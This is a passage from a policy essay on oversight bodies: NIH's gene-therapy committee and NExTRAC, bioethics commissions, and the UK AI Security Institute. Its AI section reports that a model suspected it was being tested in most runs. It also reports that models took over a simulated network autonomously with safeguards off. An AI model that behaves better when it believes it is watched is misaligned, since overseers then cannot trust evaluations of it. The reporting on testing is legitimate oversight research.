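By the 1990s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses drugs and has legal power over clinical trials, was reviewing the same experiments as the RAC. In 1995 the FDA and NIH agreed to decide jointly which trials needed the RAC's attention, according to *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*. In 1997 NIH gave up approving individual trials and left that power to the FDA. The RAC could still discuss novel trials in public and make recommendations, but researchers no longer needed its consent. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) describes this role as advisory, with no formal regulatory function.

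In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had a mild form of an inherited disorder that prevents the liver from clearing ammonia, and he controlled it with diet and drugs. The researchers had given him a corrective gene carried by a modified cold virus, and his immune system reacted violently to the virus.

NIH required researchers to report serious adverse events, meaning any grave harm to a participant's health during a trial, whatever its cause. After Gelsinger's death, it pressed teams using similar viruses for their records, and they sent hundreds of reports that NIH should already have received. Some teams had reported only to the FDA, which treats such reports as confidential, whereas NIH could discuss them in public.

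These missing reports are the strongest evidence against relying on funding conditions. Reporting was itself a condition of funding, and many researchers had neglected it for years without losing any money. NIH had depended on them to report their own breaches. The threat of losing a grant deters breaches only if the funder has another way to find out what happens in the laboratory or the clinic.

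A stronger RAC might not have saved Gelsinger. The committee had approved the trial in 1995, when it still had the power to do so. The failure that led to his death was in monitoring the trial after it began, which NIH's reporting rule already covered on paper.

### From one review in five to one in a hundred

The death brought closer scrutiny for some years, but gene therapy trials became more routine. NIH asked the Institute of Medicine, a health research body then part of the National Academies, whether the trials still needed special review. In a report issued in December 2013, the Institute's committee concluded that the work of the RAC, the FDA and local reviewers had come to overlap and was arguably redundant, and that most trials did not warrant the RAC's attention.

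It did not recommend closing the RAC. It advised NIH to keep a register of every trial and to choose one for public review only if other reviewers could not do the job adequately and at least one of the following was true:

- the trial used a new carrier, genetic material or delivery method for the first time in people;
- its safety evidence came from a new kind of animal or laboratory model whose value was unproven;
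- it involved possible toxic effects that were not widely known, so that other bodies might struggle to assess them.

The NIH director, Francis Collins, accepted this advice in a May 2014 statement (NIH, 2014). He kept the power to send any other trial to the RAC if it raised important social or ethical concerns, and promised to do so if a trial's safety was in doubt.

NIH put the new system into effect in 2016. Local ethics boards and biosafety committees would use three criteria to judge whether a trial needed RAC review, and NIH would check that the trial met them. About 20% of trials had previously gone through public review, but by NIH's assessment only 1% met the 2016 criteria for it.

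### The 2018 consultation

In August 2018 NIH proposed to end the RAC's review of individual trials and to remove the committee's roles from the Guidelines. It received 43 comments, most of which supported some parts of the plan and criticised others, according to NIH's summary (2019).

NIH argued that the RAC had finished this part of its work. The FDA had begun to license gene therapies, and researchers had to send the same plans, amendments and safety reports to two agencies, which no other field of clinical research had to do. NIH said the risks no longer justified treating gene therapy differently.

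The Immune Deficiency Foundation agreed. It represents patients with inherited immune disorders, some of whom hope gene therapy will cure them. In a submission published by NIH (2018), it called the RAC's reviews redundant and said the overlapping requirements no longer gave patients any extra protection. David Emery, a consultant who had chaired local biosafety committees for more than 300 institutions, also thought the FDA and those committees could manage without the RAC.

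Even these supporters wanted to keep NIH's public database of gene therapy trials, which the proposal would end, and the Foundation asked NIH to continue it. Emery explained that the suggested substitute, the general register ClinicalTrials.gov, was inadequate because it had no compulsory field to identify a trial as gene therapy or to record which virus and genes it used. Local committees needed those details to judge risks. NIH stopped updating the database anyway, replying that other clinical research did not have such detailed public records.

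Opponents doubted that the local committees were ready. James Trout, writing as an individual, pointed out that the number of registered committees had grown by 59% in ten years. He argued that many of the institutions involved lacked relevant expertise and that some hospital staff handled gene therapies as if they were chemotherapy. He also thought it was too early to judge the effects of the 2016 changes. Other respondents asked NIH to let local committees refer difficult trials, especially those in children, to the RAC. NIH refused, saying that local committees could bring in outside experts and that calling them incapable without the RAC would undermine their authority.

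Paul Gelsinger, Jesse's father, wrote that giving the FDA sole authority was "a great mistake at this point". He recalled that before his son's death the FDA had dropped plans for a network to share reports of adverse events among researchers. He learned from the minutes of a RAC meeting that when the committee demanded an explanation, the FDA's representative answered, "my superiors answer to industry". One remark does not prove that industry had captured the FDA, but Gelsinger might never have known about it without an open meeting and a public record. Although he wrote "We'll never know", he believed that a second set of reviewers with full information might have saved his son.

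The sharpest criticism of NIH's reasoning came from Adelman, Albritton and colleagues (2018), in *Protect NIH's DNA Advisory Committee*, a letter to *Science* with 18 signatories. NIH and the FDA had defended the proposal partly on the grounds that the RAC had reviewed only three trials in two years. Adelman and colleagues pointed out that NIH had set the RAC's agenda since accepting the Institute of Medicine's advice, so the RAC could not have chosen to review more. They are right, because a fall in reviews that NIH caused by changing the criteria cannot show that little was left worth reviewing. They also saw the plan as part of a wider trend of removing independent experts and public discussion from government decisions.

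Some respondents thought the RAC's main functions would be safer in the Guidelines than in a committee charter, an objection that turned out to be important. NIH answered that charters were the normal place to set out what a discretionary committee does, and promised to preserve the RAC as a forum for public debate.

### NExTRAC

In April 2019 NIH carried out the plan with minor changes. It renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, or NExTRAC, and asked it to consider emerging biotechnologies in general. NExTRAC would not review individual trials. It would advise on subjects NIH chose, and NIH would consult it about changes to the Guidelines only "as needed".

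NExTRAC produced four reports. The first, in 2020, was about how to identify technologies that needed public debate. Later ones covered gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population), the use of personal health data in research, and ways of involving the public in clinical studies. The charter reproduced on NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* page put the committee's cost at about $421,000 a year, including staff support.

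In May 2025 the new NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, emailed NExTRAC's members to tell them that the committee was closing, but it held its last meeting in September. Abrams (2026), in *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, gives June 2025 as the date of termination and notes that the government's database of committees lists cost cutting as the reason. Yet NIH signed a new two-year charter for the committee on 4 September and filed it on 24 September, probably because the committee still had a report to finish and needed a valid charter to meet. NIH's *NExTRAC Meeting Agenda* (2025) shows that the last meeting took place online on 29 September and lasted two hours.

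The members spent most of that meeting on their plan for involving the public in research. Bhattacharya praised the plan for addressing one of his priorities, rebuilding public trust. He also told them that closing the committee "does not represent a diminished commitment by me to seek advice". A former member told STAT that the administration was closing its eyes to the future.

### A job completed or public scrutiny lost

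The first reading is mostly right about the review of individual trials. An independent committee had found that other bodies could handle nearly all the work, the FDA had legal powers that the RAC lacked, and a patients' organisation wanted the reviews to stop. None of the opponents quoted here identified a recent trial that the RAC would have made safer. But the Institute of Medicine had wanted to keep public review for the rare trial that nobody else could assess properly, and by 2019 NIH had abolished that too, without ever showing that such trials no longer arose.

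The same reading cannot explain the end of NExTRAC, because its task was to look at whatever technology came next, and that task is never complete. Cost is not a convincing reason either, because NIH spent nearly $18 billion on clinical research alone in fiscal 2022. Abrams counts 75 advisory committees that the health department terminated in 2025, 49 of them at NIH, so the closure probably had little to do with anything NExTRAC had done. The respondents who distrusted charters were right to worry. While the Guidelines named the RAC, NIH had to announce and defend any cut in its role, and it received 43 comments when it did so. Six years later, it told NExTRAC's members about the closure by email.

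The funding conditions have outlasted the committee that helped write them. On 9 September 2025, less than three weeks before NExTRAC's final meeting, NIH began a complete revision of the Guidelines. It consulted researchers and the public through six regional listening sessions and an online portal, and published a draft in August 2026. The new policy would cover research with all biological hazards to human health, including natural pathogens and toxins, and would apply to every such project at an institution that receives any NIH money. According to NIH's comparison (2026), institutions would have to post all their incident reports on a public website, whereas people now have to request them under the Freedom of Information Act. The public would therefore learn more about accidents, but would not regain the open meetings at which the RAC questioned researchers before an experiment began.

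## The case for public deliberation on values: bioethics commissions

Jeremy Rifkin's objections to gene transfer were about the future of society, which the RAC was not set up to judge. Supporters of public deliberation regard disputes like this as the hardest part of governing a new technology and doubt that more technical expertise would resolve them. An embryologist can establish that a two-week-old human embryo has no nervous system, but has no special authority on the moral question of whether that makes it acceptable to experiment on the embryo.

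Legislators have the authority to decide moral questions, but they can seldom spend months on one, and they face pressure to take sides early. A bioethics commission is supposed to study these questions at length for them. Because its members argue in front of the press and the public, they have to offer reasons that people outside their own profession or church might accept. If they agree, legislators learn that people with opposed principles can accept the same rule, and if not, the published dissents show where members disagree.

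In 1968, Senator Walter Mondale proposed a commission on the social effects of medical advances. Many prominent doctors and scientists opposed the idea at first, telling Congress that they could resolve such issues themselves. Congress did not create a commission until 1974, two years after newspapers revealed that the Public Health Service had left hundreds of Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis for decades to study the disease. That commission was the first of a series.

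| Body | Years | Who created it | Main subject | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Commission | 1974–78 | Congress | Research on people | Its term ran out |
| Ethics Advisory Board | 1978–80 | The health department | Test-tube fertilisation | Officials moved its funds elsewhere |
| President's Commission | 1978–83 | Congress | Death, treatment of the dying, gene splicing | Its term ran out |
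| Biomedical Ethics Board | 1985–89 | Congress | None completed | Deadlock |
| National Bioethics Advisory Commission | 1995–2001 | President Clinton | Cloning, research on people | Its charter expired |
| President's Council on Bioethics | 2001–09 | President Bush | Cloning, stem cells | President Obama dissolved it |
| Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues | 2009–17 | President Obama | Synthetic biology | It closed as Obama left office |

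### The National Commission and the Belmont Report

The National Research Act of 1974 set up an eleven-member commission and required that exactly five members have done research on human subjects, which left scientists one short of a majority. The members elected as chairman Kenneth Ryan, who headed obstetrics and gynaecology at Harvard Medical School. They also included David Louisell, a law professor firmly opposed to abortion. The commission's first subject was research on living fetuses, a divisive subject. Congress had suspended most federal funding for such research until the commission reported, and gave the commission four months to do so.

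Gray, a sociologist who had worked for both this commission and its successor, wrote the best study of how the members coped (Gray 1995, in *Bioethics Commissions*). The members met for two days every month and had dinner together on the first night. They came to suspect that their executive director, an NIH official, could not be impartial about research that NIH paid for, and asked him to resign. They delivered the fetal research report in May 1975. That summer the health secretary issued rules based on it and let the research resume.

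The commission's best-known work is the Belmont Report of 1978, which set out three principles for research on people. Under "respect for persons", researchers must let people decide for themselves whether to take part, and must protect those who cannot. "Beneficence" means doing as much good and as little harm as possible, and "justice" means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. Institutional review boards, the local committees that approve such research, still use these principles.

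In 1993 Gray surveyed the commission's former members and staff. All twelve who replied thought the Belmont Report had significantly influenced bioethics, and nine thought it had a critical effect on public policy. People tend to rate their own work generously, but Gray also counted citations in medical journals and law reviews and found that the Belmont and fetal research reports were cited most.

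Three of the commission's ten reports, however, had almost no impact. One was a broad study of the implications of biomedical advances, which Mondale had asked for and which came closest to his original idea. The members had little interest in it and left much of the work to a contractor. They did far better with narrow questions about research that the health department could settle by changing its rules.

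### The duty to respond

The commission could not make those rules itself, but the health secretary was legally required to respond to its recommendations. The Act gave the secretary 60 days to publish each recommendation and invite comments, then another 180 days to decide whether to act on it. The secretary had to publish the reasons for rejecting a recommendation and had to act on any accepted one "as expeditiously as is feasible".

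For example, *Research Involving Children*, which the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects sent to the president on 6 September 1977, recommended that researchers get permission from parents and "assent" from any child capable of giving it. Review boards would judge which children were capable, though the commission expected assent from the age of seven. It also proposed that a child's refusal, at any age, should be final unless the research might benefit that child directly.

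The department published the recommendations in January 1978 and received 132 comments. Its reply, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1978), came out 189 days later, in July, slightly past the deadline. Officials accepted the idea of assent but asked the public whether to set the age for it at seven, at twelve or not at all. They dropped the separate rule on refusals, arguing that it was more consistent to seek assent from children old enough to give it. They also rejected a recommendation that a national ethics board review the most difficult studies, writing that such a board would be cumbersome and would lack expertise on any particular project. Instead, the secretary would consult a new panel of experts for each case.

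The final rule came in March 1983, more than four years after the commission closed. *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects In Research* (Department of Health and Human Services, 1983) set no age for assent and required review boards to consider children's ages, maturity and psychological state. It defined assent as a child's "affirmative agreement", so merely failing to object would not count. The commission's central idea became law and is still in force, but the rule omitted the age of seven and the veto for younger children.

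This is influence in the strict sense, because each step from recommendation to rule is documented. The duty made it awkward for the department to ignore the commission and required officials to defend their changes in public. But the last step had no fixed deadline, so officials did not have to hurry, and the duty could not guarantee a result. The department proposed regulations based on the commission's recommendations on research with people in mental institutions, but never adopted them.

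Such a duty also seems easy to forget. Staff of the next body, the President's Commission, told Gray that its report on compensation for people injured in research had failed partly because agencies did not have to respond. Yet the law on that commission's duties, *42 USC 300v1*, gave federal agencies the same 60 and 180 days to deal with recommendations about their rules and policies.

### The President's Commission

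Congress gave the President's Commission a broader mandate than its predecessor had and let it choose some of its own subjects. The president appointed its members for staggered terms, and 21 people served in its eleven seats. Ronald Reagan replaced eight members in its last year, and some staff complained that the new members had weakened a report on access to health care. Because of this turnover, the commission depended heavily on its staff, led by Alexander Capron, an expert on law and medicine.

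Its first report, "Defining Death" (1981), addressed a problem created by ventilators, which could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had stopped working. State laws differed on whether such a patient was dead. The commission endorsed a model law, drafted with the main legal and medical associations, under which a person is dead once either circulation and breathing or all functions of the brain have irreversibly stopped. Most states adopted the definition. Because the commission gave legislators wording to copy, its influence is unusually easy to trace, though the associations deserve part of the credit.

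Several former staff members were still angry about this report when Gray surveyed them twelve years later. They thought its reasoning was incoherent and said that Capron had suppressed dissent to protect an emerging consensus. Philosophers have published similar criticisms. The commission gave the states a definition of death they could use, but it did not settle what death is. That result may satisfy supporters of public deliberation who mainly want a workable rule, but it falls short of the careful public reasoning they promise.

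"Splicing Life" began with a letter to President Carter in 1980 from Protestant, Jewish and Catholic leaders who feared the rapid growth of genetic engineering. The report prompted a congressional hearing and led to the RAC's reviews of gene therapy. Some of the commission's own people found its tone too "soothing".

The President's Commission had its greatest success with a subject that Congress had not assigned. "Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment" (1983), on when doctors may stop treating dying patients, grew out of its work on death. By 1993 Gray had found 36 court cases that cited the report, including three in the Supreme Court. Families and hospitals were bringing such cases to the courts, which had little other guidance.

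A less striking recommendation took much longer to take effect. In 1981 the commission proposed that all federal agencies adopt the same rules for research on people. According to the Federal Register, an interagency committee published a model policy in 1986 and a proposed common rule in 1988, and the final version followed in 1991. Some of the commission's own former members and staff seem to have missed this result. Of the fourteen who answered Gray's survey, only two credited the report with a critical effect on policy, and five thought it was gathering dust.

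### Two boards and abortion

A recommendation by the National Commission led to the Ethics Advisory Board, a standing panel in the health department. In 1979 the board concluded that research on fertilising human eggs in the laboratory could be ethically acceptable, but not beyond 14 days after fertilisation. Officials closed the board the next year. *Bioethics Committees and Commissions* counts four documents from its roughly two years of work.

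The closure blocked federal funding for research on test-tube fertilisation, because department regulations required an ethics advisory board to review such research before it could be funded. Successive secretaries declined to appoint a new board, which gave opponents of embryo research an effective funding ban without their having to win a vote. The ban lasted until Congress removed the review requirement in 1993.

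Congress then tried to run a bioethics body itself. In 1985 it created a Biomedical Ethics Board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties like OTA's board. The legislators had to appoint a committee of outside experts to do the work, and supporters and opponents of abortion rights fought over the choices for more than two years. The committee had barely begun to meet when the board deadlocked again and the funding stopped. It closed in 1989 without issuing a report. OTA's *Biomedical Ethics in U.S. Public Policy* later reviewed the history of the federal bioethics bodies, while Congress was considering another attempt.

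An even split between the parties had protected OTA because both wanted reliable information on most of its subjects. On abortion, each side mainly wanted to stop the other from gaining an official platform, and an even split gave both a veto. The National Commission had faced the same conflict in 1975 and still produced a report. But the health secretary had appointed its members, so they could start work at once, and they had a deadline on which research money depended.

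The Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995) lists fetal and embryo research and the public health response to AIDS among the issues left unresolved after the President's Commission closed. The case for public deliberation is strongest for these disputes, but politicians could not agree on who should deliberate.

### Cloning, and what RAND found

President Clinton created the National Bioethics Advisory Commission by executive order in 1995. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell, and Clinton gave the commission 90 days to report on cloning people. It concluded in June that trying to create a child this way was morally unacceptable for the time being, mainly because the technique was unsafe. It recommended a federal ban that would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it.

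Clinton proposed a bill with a five-year ban and a clause requiring the commission to report again before the ban expired. The bill followed the commission's advice closely, but Congress could not agree on whether a ban should also cover cloned embryos used only for research, and passed nothing. *Cloning Human Beings* (Eiseman, 1999) reports that five states had banned human cloning. Those laws are weak evidence of the commission's influence, because Dolly had alarmed the public well before the commission reported.

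*The National Bioethics Advisory Commission* (2003), Elisa Eiseman's study for the research organisation RAND, is the fullest attempt to measure what the commission achieved. The commission had produced six reports containing 120 recommendations, on subjects that also included stem cells, research on people with mental disorders and American-sponsored drug trials in poor countries. Eiseman traced how the president, Congress, federal agencies, scientific societies, foundations, other countries and international bodies responded. She found that Congress had passed no law based on any of the recommendations, but that federal agencies, particularly NIH, had adopted several and issued research guidelines based on them.

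The result is modest, even though Eiseman prepared the study for the commission itself, according to its catalogue record. The study records who responded to a recommendation, but this doesn't prove that the recommendation caused the response, because an agency may adopt a rule it was already planning. The study also appeared only two years after the commission closed, while the common rule for research on people had taken ten years. "Several" out of 120 is therefore probably an underestimate of the eventual total, though nothing suggests that the true figure is high.

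### Ethicists chosen by the president

President Bush announced his Council on Bioethics in the same August 2001 speech in which he restricted federal funding for embryonic stem cell research. The council therefore had no part in the most important bioethics decision of his presidency. Its chairman, Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher, wanted it to ask what medicine is for and what makes a life fully human. In 2002 its members unanimously opposed cloning to produce children but split over cloning embryos for research. Ten wanted a four-year moratorium, and seven would have allowed the research under regulation.

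In February 2004 the White House removed two of the seven, the cell biologist Elizabeth Blackburn and the ethicist William May. Three new members joined, and critics thought their published views were closer to Kass's. Kass denied that the changes were political, and the White House pointed out that the members' terms had expired. Blackburn, who later won a Nobel Prize, said she had lost her place because she disagreed with the administration. The evidence does not prove the motive, but the changes still damaged the council. A mixed panel's agreement carries weight because its members started from different positions, and it carries less if people suspect the president chose members who already agreed.

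Appointing people who disagree with the president also has a drawback. The Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, complains that bioethics commissions' moral premises conflicted with those of the administrations they advised, which made their recommendations "both controversial and unhelpful". Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist who thought that abortion politics had trapped the commissions, proposed in *Free the National Bioethics Commission*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that Congress share the appointments with the president. That would make it harder for one president to shape a panel, but the experience of 1985 to 1989 suggests that it might also leave seats empty.

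Obama dissolved the council in 2009. BioEdge's *Amitai Etzioni wants Biden to form bioethics commission* reports both praise for the council's philosophical depth and complaints that it was unreasonably conservative. Obama's staff said they wanted a body that would offer practical policy options. The new Presidential Commission got its first subject in May 2010, when the geneticist Craig Venter's institute announced a bacterium with a genome that chemists had assembled. Seven months later the commission made 18 recommendations on synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological systems. It saw no need for a moratorium or new laws, and advised "prudent vigilance", with the White House coordinating the agencies involved. Dozens of environmental and civic groups wanted a moratorium and rejected the report.

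Agencies had no legal duty to respond to this commission, and since it mostly endorsed the existing rules, its influence on synthetic biology is hard to detect. Advocates of a new commission credit the earlier one's other work with shaping federal spending on brain research. The earlier commission's last report was about deliberation. The Center for Genetics and Society describes the members as optimistic that "democratic deliberation" could produce agreement on substantive policy despite deep ideological division.

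The United States has apparently had no national bioethics commission since that one closed in 2017. In March 2022 the presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the National Academy of Medicine asked the White House to set one up again (Galvin, 2022, *NAS and NAM Presidents, Other Experts Urge Biden Administration to Reinstate Presidential Bioethics Commission*). President Biden did not do so, and there is no sign of a new commission under President Trump. The gap covers the whole COVID-19 pandemic, when officials had to decide who should get scarce vaccines first.

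### Warnock and the 14-day rule

In 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived outside the body, the British government appointed a committee of inquiry to consider embryo research. The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired it, and its members included doctors, scientists, lawyers, a theologian and social workers. In 1984 a majority recommended allowing research on human embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point the primitive streak appears, a line of cells that marks the future axis of the body. Before then an embryo can split into twins, so the majority saw the streak as the beginning of a distinct individual. Three members dissented and opposed all research on embryos.

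Biology helped the committee choose a line, but it could not show that the line mattered morally. Warnock defended it largely on practical grounds. In an interview quoted by BioEdge, she called the 14-day limit "the only reason it managed to get through Parliament". A fixed number of days reassured people who feared that research would expand step by step, because anyone could count the days and exceeding the limit would be a crime.

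Parliament was hard to persuade. In early 1985 the House of Commons gave strong initial support to a private member's bill that would have banned all embryo research, and opponents blocked it only by using up the time available for debate. Scientists and patients' groups then campaigned for five years. In 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow the research, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act made the 14-day limit law. The Act also created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses every project. *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo* notes that the Act closely follows the outlines of Warnock's report.

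Comparing Britain with the United States helps isolate what the committee contributed. The Ethics Advisory Board had proposed the same limit five years before Warnock. The Baker Institute (2022) notes that American scientists still use it as a guide, but that it never became US law. The quality of the idea therefore cannot explain the different outcomes. Britain had a government willing to introduce a bill and a campaign to support it, while the US government closed its board and did not pursue the question. Australia, Canada, Japan and several other countries have also adopted the rule.

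Scientists had no reliable way to keep embryos alive for 14 days in 1990, so the limit barely restricted their work. They can now grow embryos for longer, and in 2024 the HFEA recommended changing the law to allow it. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* gives the proposed new limit as 28 days. In June 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, credited the Warnock report's ethical foundations for the Act's long life but urged the government to update the law. The regulator can only advise on the limit because Parliament kept the decision for itself, which makes the rule stable but slow to change.

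### France's permanent committee

France has avoided the American cycle of closure and replacement. President Mitterrand created the National Consultative Ethics Committee in 1983, and Parliament later wrote it into law. The committee can choose its own subjects, and its opinions are not binding. Since 2011, French law has required the committee to organise a public debate before any major reform of the bioethics laws. Parliament also has to review those laws at regular intervals, so the committee can expect legislators to return to its subjects, which no American commission could.

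A permanent committee can also change its mind. In 2005 the French committee opposed giving single women and lesbian couples access to fertility treatment with donated sperm. In 2017, with different members, it supported giving them access. It ran a national consultation in 2018, and Parliament changed the law in 2021. Emmanuel Macron had promised the reform when he ran for president, so the committee probably made it easier to pass but didn't cause it.

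### Did commissions narrow the debate?

The sociologist John Evans thinks that such commissions did harm even when governments listened to them. In *Playing God?* (2002), he traces the American debate on human genetic engineering from the late 1950s to the 1990s. Early on, theologians and scientists had what Evans calls a "thick" debate about ends, such as whether people should try to improve the human species at all. In the later "thin" debate, writers mostly took a few ends for granted, including individual choice and the avoidance of harm, and argued only about which techniques served them.

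According to Ritola's review of *Playing God?*, Evans attributes the change to competition between professions. He rejects two familiar explanations, that a more diverse democracy needs a language everyone can share and that long historical forces made all public argument more technical. In his account, scientists feared that theologians' criticisms would lead legislators to regulate them, and they preferred to deal with advisory commissions. Commissions needed a method that gave clear answers and looked neutral, and the new profession of bioethics offered one in short lists of principles like Belmont's. Theologians could take part only by translating their concerns into those terms. In *Squelching moral debate*, a sympathetic review in a Christian magazine, Lammers (2002) agrees that religious voices lost their place and that the debate became poorer for it.

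"Splicing Life" fits this account well. Religious leaders had asked about the proper limits of human power, and the practical result was a procedure for reviewing experiments one at a time. The National Commission fits it too. Gray found its members more interested in recommendations they could agree on than in a rigorous argument for them. Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who worked for that commission, noticed that members often agreed on what to do in a particular case but gave incompatible reasons.

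Toulmin saw this as a strength, and his observation suggests a reply to Evans. If people of different faiths can agree on how to protect a child in a medical experiment, it would be wrong to withhold that protection until they also agree on why. Another reply is that governments set the questions. In *Reflections on the National Bioethics Advisory Commission and Models of Public Bioethics*, Childress (2017), who served on that commission, recalls that the executive order creating it made protecting research subjects its "first priority". The commission also invited Jewish, Christian and Muslim thinkers to testify on cloning, though it based its main conclusion on safety, the consideration they were least likely to dispute.

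The Bush council is the best test of whether a commission can hold a thick debate. Kass deliberately steered it towards human dignity and the purposes of medicine, so the thinning Evans describes is not inevitable. But the council changed little in law, and its members divided on research cloning much as the country did. Evans has a good case that the most influential bodies narrowed the question. Narrowing it probably gave them more influence, because a health department can turn a thin conclusion into a regulation.

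French law addresses part of the complaint by reserving five seats on the national committee for people from the country's main philosophical and spiritual traditions. This guarantees believers a place on the committee, but they face the same pressure to translate because they still have to persuade colleagues who do not share their faith.

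## The case for a government laboratory: the UK AI Security Institute

A bioethics commission can debate whether a technology is acceptable, but finding out what a new AI model can do requires running it. The people best placed to do this are employees of the few companies that build frontier AI. They study a model before its release, know how they trained it, and decide how much to publish. A government without its own testers has to take their word for what the model can do or wait until the public is already using it.

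Supporters of a government laboratory think frontier AI is unlike most of the subjects that OTA and the RAC handled. OTA could judge the polygraph from research others had published, and the RAC could assess a gene-transfer experiment from a written plan. But much of the evidence about a new AI model is private, and a finding about last year's model may be badly wrong about this year's. Supporters therefore think the state should employ people who can produce the evidence themselves.

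Besides checking companies' claims, such a laboratory could test for harms that a company has no commercial reason to examine. It could also draw on secret knowledge of how hostile states and criminals operate, which intelligence agencies would hesitate to share with a company. Running many tests would also give its staff a better idea of which claims to doubt, even when there is no time to test them.

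### From taskforce to institute

Britain's attempt began in 2023 with a taskforce and £100 million. That November, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute, at an international summit at Bletchley Park.

Labour kept the institute after winning power in 2024 but renamed it. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech, which many people consider part of AI safety.

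A bigger upheaval came in July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and his government disbanded the science department, the institute's parent. Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, reports that this put the new government under pressure to clarify its funding and strategy for AI and science. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Because it had been a directorate of the old department, its survival depended on ministers, who evidently wanted to keep it. Burnham later credited Sunak with creating "a global asset".

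On 24 October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing new systems, research and technical standards. The increase is larger than the taskforce's starting budget. The same package included £165 million for protection against biological threats, £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in the software of critical infrastructure, and £60 million for AI-based cyber defences. The government has since spoken of £500 million in the Budget for AI testing and cyber defence, which probably includes the £120 million.

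The AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical staff. OTA had a similar number of permanent staff to cover every technology Congress asked about. The institute's 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, describes it as the largest and best-funded team of its kind in the world. A claim made to attract applicants may be exaggerated, but few governments have spent nearly as much on testing AI.

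### How testers evaluate a model

Before testers can evaluate an unreleased model, they need an agreement with the company, because only the company can provide the model. The agreement has to settle which version the testers will get, how long they will have it, and whether the company will switch off the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests. Switching them off lets the testers measure what the model could do for somebody who got round them. The testers need separate tests to find out whether the safeguards hold.

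The testers then choose a possible harm, work out what a person would have to do to cause it, and build a task that stands in for it. The task must be safe to run, easy to score, and hard enough to separate a strong model from a weaker one. The last requirement has become difficult to meet as models have improved.

Next, the testers try to get the best performance they can from the model, because a low score might mean only that their instructions were poor, and a determined criminal would keep trying. The AI Safety Institute's *Research Scientist*, a job advertisement from before the institute was renamed, describes a team for this stage. Its members improve the instructions, train the model further, and build "scaffolding", software around the model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks.

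Staff run the task many times, since a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and they give older models the same task for comparison. They read the logs to see how a model succeeded and whether a mistake in the test helped it. Then they write up the results. A recent institute job advertisement for a specialist in biological AI lists technical reports, briefings and recommendations for senior officials among the duties. The institute also publishes some results.

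Tests of what a model can do are easier to trust than tests of how it behaves, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the institute's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected in 85% of runs that it was being tested. Good behaviour in such runs is weak evidence of how the model would act when it believed nobody was watching.

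### A test that lasted one round

The institute's best-known tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that people or AI models can attack without harming anyone. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of them, a simulation of a small company with weak defences. The institute then built harder ranges.

The hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The institute built it with SpecterOps, a security company, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy had stronger security controls than the April range, and its builders left no deliberate weakness for a model to find. They tested three OpenAI models on it. The figures below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2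 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models had no human help. Besides applying known tools, they formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired tools of their own, which the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges.

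Twelve successes in twelve runs are enough to show that the result was not luck. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate below about 78% on this network would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve. The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded, is even more informative because all three models faced the same network.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the main reasons for caution in applying the result to a real company: the safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Real defenders might have noticed an intruder at work for 15 hours. The test shows that the model can find its own way through a well-secured network, but not how often it would get through one that people were actively defending.

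The test also gives mixed support to the case for a government laboratory. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability when it launched the model in November, and the institute concluded that its results supported that rating. A government that had simply believed OpenAI would have reached the same conclusion. But officials could not have known before the test that OpenAI's rating was right, and a company that expects an outside check has more reason to be accurate.

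Henry de Zoete, who leads the institute, wrote that his team had expected the range to last much longer. Now that two models succeed every time, the institute can no longer use Zero Energy to measure differences between strong models. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost only about $2,000 at the median cost. The expensive part is the months of skilled work that go into each new test, so the institute's usefulness depends heavily on whom it can hire.

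### Paying for scarce people

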